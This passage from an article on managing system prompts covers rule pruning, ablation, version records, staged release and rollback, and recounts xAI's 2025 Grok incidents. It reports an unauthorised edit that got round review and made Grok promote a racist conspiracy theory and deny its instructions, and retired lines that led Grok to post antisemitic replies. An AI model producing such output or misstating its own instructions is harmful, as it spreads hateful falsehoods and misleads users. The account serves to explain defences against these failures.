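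However, the same guide also suggests several new passages to add, including one for a model that proposes a next step and waits for confirmation instead of carrying on. New models have their own habits, so developers who remove old corrections from a prompt will probably need to add some new ones.

### Rules that only look redundant

Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements in existing prompts without being told to, which is the best evidence that prompts contain unnecessary rules. The prompts came from Anthropic, Google and popular custom versions of ChatGPT, so professionals write redundant rules too.

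That figure doesn't mean a developer can safely delete two thirds of a prompt. The threshold was 98% of outputs, so with 100 test examples per task, a model could fail twice and still qualify. That failure rate matters far more when the requirement is to avoid recommending a dangerous activity than when it is to open with a summary. Models also met far fewer of the requirements that apply only in some situations, and they can't infer a company's own policies, such as the kitchenware shop's 30-day limit on refunds.

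Rules against rare failures are especially easy to mistake for clutter. Suppose one in 500 of the shop's customers reports a failed payment, and the assistant would ask about half of them for a card number if no rule prohibited it. If the team drew its 120 test cases at random from ordinary conversations, there is a 79% chance that none involves a failed payment, so the team could delete the rule and see no change in its scores. With 5,000 conversations a day, the assistant would then ask about five people a day for their card numbers.

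Although Anthropic cut so much from Claude Code, it tells other companies to add a rule of this kind. Its *Prompting best practices* gives developers whose users might ask about medicine doses a long passage to add to their system prompts "exactly as written", with different wording for different models. When someone asks how much of a non-prescription medicine to give a child, the passage requires Claude to rely on the packaging instead of what it remembers, because a small error can seriously harm a toddler. Few companies' test suites would include a question about children's doses.

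OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises reserving words like "always" and "never" for safety rules, required output fields and actions that must never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends explaining how to decide.

Anthropic measured no loss on coding evaluations, but these wouldn't test most rules about anything else, and its tests had missed the effect of the word limit for weeks. It also didn't shorten the prompt for every model. In the captured Claude Code prompts described in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, the one for Opus 4.8 fell from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature off, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 kept the full rules.

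### Moving a prompt to a new model

A change of model is the natural time to review old rules, because the team has to rerun its tests anyway. The team may have little choice about when to change models. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how their company, Tursio, had to do so twice. Tursio sells a search program that turns questions about a company's data into database queries, and built it on GPT-4-32k. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting that model down, but only three months' notice for the replacement, GPT-4.5-preview.

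Tursio's old prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k. The same prompts passed 97.3% of the tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely than its predecessor but inferred less. For example, when someone asked how a figure had changed "over time", it left out the command to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview made similar mistakes and added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read.

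The team restored the score on GPT-4.1 to 100% by making the prompts longer. A prompt for extracting search filters went from two formatting instructions to eight and gained a strict output format. This newer model therefore needed more rules, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic report that their latest models need fewer. The team revises prompts until every test passes, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Tripathi and colleagues recognise that regression tests protect only the current workload, and they built another set of 110 questions from customers' queries for future moves to other models.

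Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect changing models to require as much prompt work as building the application did, though they didn't measure this. That work may be one reason companies stay with old models. Breunig cites a Datadog report from March 2026 in which GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most used model in the traffic Datadog observed. Price and inertia probably contributed too.

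For moving a prompt to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised starting over with the smallest prompt that does the job and adding to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same evaluations.

Rewriting a prompt from scratch suits a team whose tests cover nearly everything it cares about, because a test will fail if a rule it still needs is missing. Most teams would be safer removing groups of rules from a working prompt. Chakrabarti found some evidence for this in 11 repositories where someone had rewritten an agent's instruction file. The rewrites cut about three quarters of the instructions, and the share of requirements that agents satisfied fell from 42.1% to 37.5%, so some of the deleted rules were evidently useful.

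Whichever way a team removes a rule, it should keep the test for the next change of model.

### Two lines that do the same job

Testing one line at a time to find unnecessary rules, a form of ablation, can give a badly misleading result. Suppose the payments section of the kitchenware shop's prompt includes "Never ask a customer for a card number." After a complaint, someone who hadn't noticed that line added "Do not collect payment details in the chat" to the privacy section. The shop has since written 30 test cases about failed payments, and a developer who wants to shorten the prompt runs them on four versions of it.

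| Version of the prompt | Cases passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Both lines | 30 |
| Without the payments line | 30 |
| Without the privacy line | 30 |
| Without either line | 14 |

A developer who stopped after the first three versions would conclude that neither line does anything and delete both. The assistant would then fail more than half of these cases. The individual tests were correct, since either line is unnecessary as long as the other is present.

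Chakrabarti points out that ruling out every such interaction would mean testing every combination of lines. The median instruction file in that study had 39 instructions, which allow about 550 billion combinations. But a team doesn't need the shortest possible prompt, so it can delete one line at a time, rerunning the tests after each deletion and continuing from the shortened prompt. Once the payments line is gone, removing the privacy line makes 16 cases fail, so the developer puts it back. The whole process takes one run of the suite per line, or 39 for the median file.

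If deleting each rule causes one more failure in 30 test cases, the developer could dismiss every loss as chance and end up with a much worse prompt. The team should therefore compare each shortened version with the original prompt as well as with the previous version.

Removing lines in groups is faster and catches duplicates sooner. The developer would take out every line about payment details at once. If the 30 cases still passed, the developer could delete all of those lines after one test. If not, the developer would put half of them back and test again. The developer has to group lines by the behaviour they control, not by their position in the prompt, because duplicates are often in different sections, as were the three copies of Claude Code's rule about reading files before editing them.

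Removing lines in groups also shows which lines are needed only because of other lines. For example, the sentence about delivery dates in the shop's refund rule is there only to limit a side effect of that rule. If a new model checks the refund policy without being told, removing only that sentence may make the delivery cases fail again, so the sentence will look essential. But the refund and delivery cases may all pass if the developer removes the whole rule.

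### A test, a reason and an owner for each rule

A team can avoid much of this investigation by recording a few facts when it adds a rule. The entry for the payments line might list the complaint that prompted the rule, the model in use at the time, the 30 test cases and the person responsible for payments. If the tests pass without the rule, that person decides whether to delete it. If a rule has no test, its owner has to say what failure it prevents, and the team writes a test for that failure before trying to delete the rule. Test cases for a rare and serious failure have to create the situation deliberately, as the failed-payment cases do.

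*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) proposes a similar routine for coding agents. Maintainers would state who will review the instructions and when: after an agent's error, after a change to the project, and at regular intervals. Regular reviews are needed because 40.4% of the files in one part of the study had only one recorded change. After an error, reviewers should first establish whether the instructions contributed to it, which would prevent some special-case rules from being written.

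Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also proposes recording a date for retesting each rule, and tried a method that goes back to the point just before a fix and gives the agent the original task again, with and without the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of five such tasks. One failure, out-of-date counts in the documentation, came back in all three runs without the automatic check that prevents it. The other three failures did not occur in any of the reruns, with or without the fix. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

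This is limited evidence for deleting rules, because only one of those three cases tested a written rule, which was that the agent should check for newer decisions before quoting an old one. Three runs are also too few to show that a failure is gone. Some rules may never have worked. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated how long tasks would take in two of three runs, whether or not the prompt included the rule against it.

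Written reasons seem to help language models prune prompts too. In a simulation, Chakrabarti had models maintain a prompt for 51 rounds using only reports of which tests had failed. Without comments, the prompts ended up with 211.3% more instructions than the reference version. When the models could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it and what had been tried, the prompts ended up with 1.4% more. Both sets of prompts satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements. The model that did the tasks never received the comments, so they didn't add to its instructions.

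On the 11 real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed the missing reasons for instructions from each project's history. With those reasons, another model removed 17% of the instructions, and agents then satisfied 44.2% of requirements, up from 42.1%. Without the reasons, it removed only 6%, and agents satisfied 37.6%. The experiment was small and Chakrabarti ran it once, but it suggests that a team with an old, unexplained prompt can recover some of the reasons before deleting instructions.

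Developers can remove some rules from the prompt because software can enforce them better. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. The shop could use a program to block any reply that asks for a card number. Deleting both lines by mistake would then do less harm.

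## Version control, review and staged release of prompt changes

A record of why each rule exists is useful only if the team also knows which rules the model received on a given day. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what developers need to know when they change a prompt inside a program. They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 at work and surveyed 50. They identified 50 needs, such as finding out which version ran, why someone changed it and whether the new version does worse. They then examined 72 research and commercial tools and found 16 needs, including four of the most important, that no tool supported. Even where a tool could help, most developers did the work by hand.

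### What a version record contains

Version control, which programmers use to save and date changes to code, keeps every past version of a prompt file. But the file is usually a template, and Liang and colleagues distinguish its text from the values that fill its slots and from the settings sent to the model with it. Changing any of these can change the model's answer. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026, it changed a setting, so the prompt file's history would not have shown the change.

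For the kitchenware shop's narrower refund rule, a full record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | The finished prompt as the model receives it, after the software has filled the template |
| Model | The provider's dated version, because the model behind a name can change |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, maximum length of a reply, and temperature, which controls how much answers vary |
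| Tools | The descriptions of the policy search, order lookup, parcel lookup and transfer to staff |
| People | The developer who wrote the rule and the head of customer service, who approved it |
| Reason | Customers complained of promised refunds that the shop wouldn't pay |
| Tests | 111 of 120 cases passed, up from 96; delivery 37 of 40, down from 38 |

The shop's software can also compute a hash of each finished prompt, a short code that changes if even one character changes, and store it with the reply. When a customer complains in March about a promise made in January, the shop can look up the exact instructions behind it. The date and the customer's name would change the hash every time, so the software has to leave those slots blank when computing it and store their values separately. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes similar logs for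 public bodies, linking each output to the exact prompt version that produced it.

A company that uses another firm's model can't record everything the model receives. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison reproduces text that he couldn't confirm but suspected was part of the hidden prompt OpenAI adds to GPT-5 requests. The text sets a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. If OpenAI raised that number to 5, customers would probably get longer answers, and their own records wouldn't show why. A team can watch for such changes by running a small, fixed set of tests every day. If the scores drop on a day when the team changed nothing, the provider is the likely cause.

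### What review and staged release catch

A reviewer who reads an edit before it is merged (made part of the version that ships) can object to anything in it, not just what the suite tests. The shop's head of customer service would notice a rule that counted the 30 days from the purchase, even if the LLM judge made the same mistake and passed every case. A reviewer can also ask whether the company should want the change at all, which pass rates don't measure. Reviewers usually see only the changed lines, but they also need the finished prompt, because a new rule may contradict one several pages away.

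OpenAI's public Codex repository has an example of a reasonable explanation for a prompt change. In an entry in the history of *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), Gabriel Peal made it more explicit that the model should always label code blocks with their programming language. Peal explained that unlabelled blocks made the editor extension guess the language and sometimes highlight the code wrongly. Someone who later wants to delete the line can check whether the extension still has to guess. The message doesn't include test results, so it doesn't show whether the new wording worked.

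A staged release can catch faults that neither the suite nor the reviewer foresaw, but it takes longer than a full release to expose rare ones. Suppose an edit makes the assistant tell one customer in 500 to pay the postage on something that arrived broken. The shop needs about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance that this happens at least once. At 5,000 conversations a day, that takes about seven hours if every customer gets the new prompt and six days if 5% do.

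A small release affects fewer customers while the team notices the fault, finds the cause and withdraws the edit. If that takes two days, a full release gives about 20 customers the wrong answer, while a 5% release gives it to one. The team should compare those customers with the ones who still have the old prompt on the same days, since complaints may rise before Christmas regardless of the prompt. It should also avoid releasing several changes to different groups at once, because that made Claude Code's decline so hard to trace.

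Some faults also take time to appear. A customer who gets a false promise of a refund may not complain until two weeks later, when the shop refuses the return. An observation period, like those Anthropic promised for Claude Code, keeps a change at one stage for a fixed time before more people get it. The period for a refund rule should be at least as long as a typical return takes, while a day may be enough for a rule about bullet points.

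If a bad change gets through review and staged release, a rollback limits the damage, provided the team restores everything that changed together. Suppose a team moves to a new model on Monday and edits the prompt for it on Wednesday. Restoring only last week's prompt would pair it with the new model, a combination that the team may not have tested. It is safer to store the prompt, model, settings and tool descriptions as one release and roll them back together.

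### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's public replies to users who mention it on X. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

When users asked Grok how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player had earned, it wrote about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok apologising for going off topic and then immediately doing it again. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, but denied to CNBC that it had been programmed to promote the idea.

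xAI restored the earlier prompt. It said that the edit broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had got round the review process, but it didn't say what happened to the people responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed.

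xAI had already had a warning. In February, an edit made Grok ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes the post, which Babuschkin later deleted. So xAI knew by then that one person could change the live prompt alone, and three months later that was still possible.

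The May edit might also have had a side effect. On 15 May, Grok's output cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that Grok had instructions to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general and applied them to the Holocaust, which would be another case of a rule applied too widely. But the text of those instructions comes from Grok itself, and xAI hasn't confirmed the connection.

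### The retired instructions of July 2025

In July, xAI's safeguards failed in a different way. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of the X bot went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and added retired instructions to the prompt. The bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without encouragement from users.

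xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon, so the bot ran for some three hours or more after the company knew something was wrong. Round-the-clock monitoring should have made it possible to switch the bot off sooner.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations on the instructions and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing. The company removed the retired code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

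xAI blamed the incident on lines that had never appeared in its published prompts. Outsiders had first suspected a different edit, which xAI had made in its public prompt repository days before the incident. That edit told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 10 July, Willison guessed that these lines were the root of the problem. Two days later, he added a correction based on xAI's explanation.

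xAI evidently didn't think the public edit was the cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the prompt issued after the incident still encouraged politically incorrect claims, though it now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". But the retired lines may have done most of their harm in combination with the public ones. xAI gave no figures from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

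The prompt alone may not explain the behaviour. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism. If he is right, the lines that were later removed triggered the behaviour, but Grok's training had made it susceptible to them. Musk said at the time that Grok had been too compliant with users, which could be a fault in either the prompt or the training.

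The rollback didn't undo everything, because the incident left behind the meme that led to the surname patch of 15 July.

### Controlling what is live

The May incident was a failure of access control, because somebody could change the live prompt without approval. In July, xAI didn't know what text was live. A version history of the prompt file would not have prevented either incident. At best it would have recorded the May edit after the fact, and it might not have shown any change on 7 July, because the fault was in the code that assembled the prompt.

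To prevent a repeat of the May incident, a company can allow only its release software to write to the live system, and configure that software to reject any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. Emergencies need a faster route, but that route can also require two people and alert the rest of the team, to discourage people from using it to bypass review.

Preventing a repeat of the July incident requires a test that builds the finished prompt from the current code and compares it with the last approved text. The test has to run on every software change, including those made by engineers who don't know they are affecting a prompt. It would have shown the retired lines as an unexplained addition before the update went live. xAI could also have deleted those lines when it stopped using them, since version control would have kept a copy.

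A further check, using hashes, would have caught both incidents. Just before each request goes to the model, the software computes the prompt's hash and looks it up in a list of approved versions. If the hash isn't on the list, the software alerts someone or falls back on the last approved prompt. This check only establishes that someone approved the text, so a harmful edit that passed review would also pass the check.

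Templates make the list of approved versions longer. xAI's published template for Grok 3 has one switch for web search and another for memory, so these two alone allow four prompts. Ten such switches would allow 1,024. A team can list the combinations it uses, or approve each block of text separately, along with the order in which the software joins the blocks.

### What developers publish

*Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded to the May incident by defending a right to know what an AI is doing. Few companies have followed xAI's example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reviewed nine developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their deployed models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI, Google and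 Mistral have signed the code, but as of June 2026 they had not published their chatbots' prompts.

xAI no longer seems to maintain its repository. In November 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the last update and listed 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests, so much of the public feedback it had asked for was waiting for an answer. It did update the prompts later that autumn. But the Future of Life Institute dates the latest change to December 2025, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which tracks activity on GitHub, rated the repository inactive at the end of May 2026. There is no evidence that xAI has resumed updates since.

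Even when xAI was updating the repository, employees copied the prompts into it by hand, and the July lines never appeared there. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. In July 2026, xAI released the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the part that assembles the model's context. According to *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* (2026), the code came as a single commit with no earlier history. Readers can therefore study how the agent worked at that point, but not which instructions xAI had tried and dropped.

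Anthropic's *System prompts* links to dated prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps. The Future of Life Institute counted 25 versions for 13 models in June 2026, and seven of the models had only one version. Anthropic doesn't publish the tests or internal discussion behind each change, so outsiders have to infer its reasons. For example, Anthropic added a long passage banning the reproduction of song lyrics to Fable 5.1's prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

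Deletions are harder to interpret. Willison's archive includes a summary of each change, written by an OpenAI model because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompt. According to the summary for Fable 5.1, the prompt no longer includes rules, meant to discourage dependence on Claude, against thanking users for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. Anthropic may have decided that the new model doesn't need those rules, or it may have moved them to an unpublished block, as it seems to have done with the rules for ending abusive conversations.

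OpenAI publishes more about Codex than about ChatGPT. It describes the Codex command-line agent as fully open source and suggests that developers base their own prompts on its standard one. An August 2026 release listed in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* still included readable prompt files. The repository also contains text that the agent adds during a session, such as the prompts Willison found for keeping it working towards a goal. Outsiders can see who changed a line and often why, which Anthropic's pages don't show. They can't see anything OpenAI's servers add afterwards.

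A published prompt also can't show changes to the model or to other controls. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI retrained the model or adjusted something on its servers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

Users of a website cannot easily check that the published prompt is the one in use. Programs that run on the user's own computer, such as Claude Code, are easier to check. By June 2026, the software team Piebald (2026) had collected 515 of Claude Code's prompts and listed the changes across 216 versions. It updates the collection within minutes of each release.
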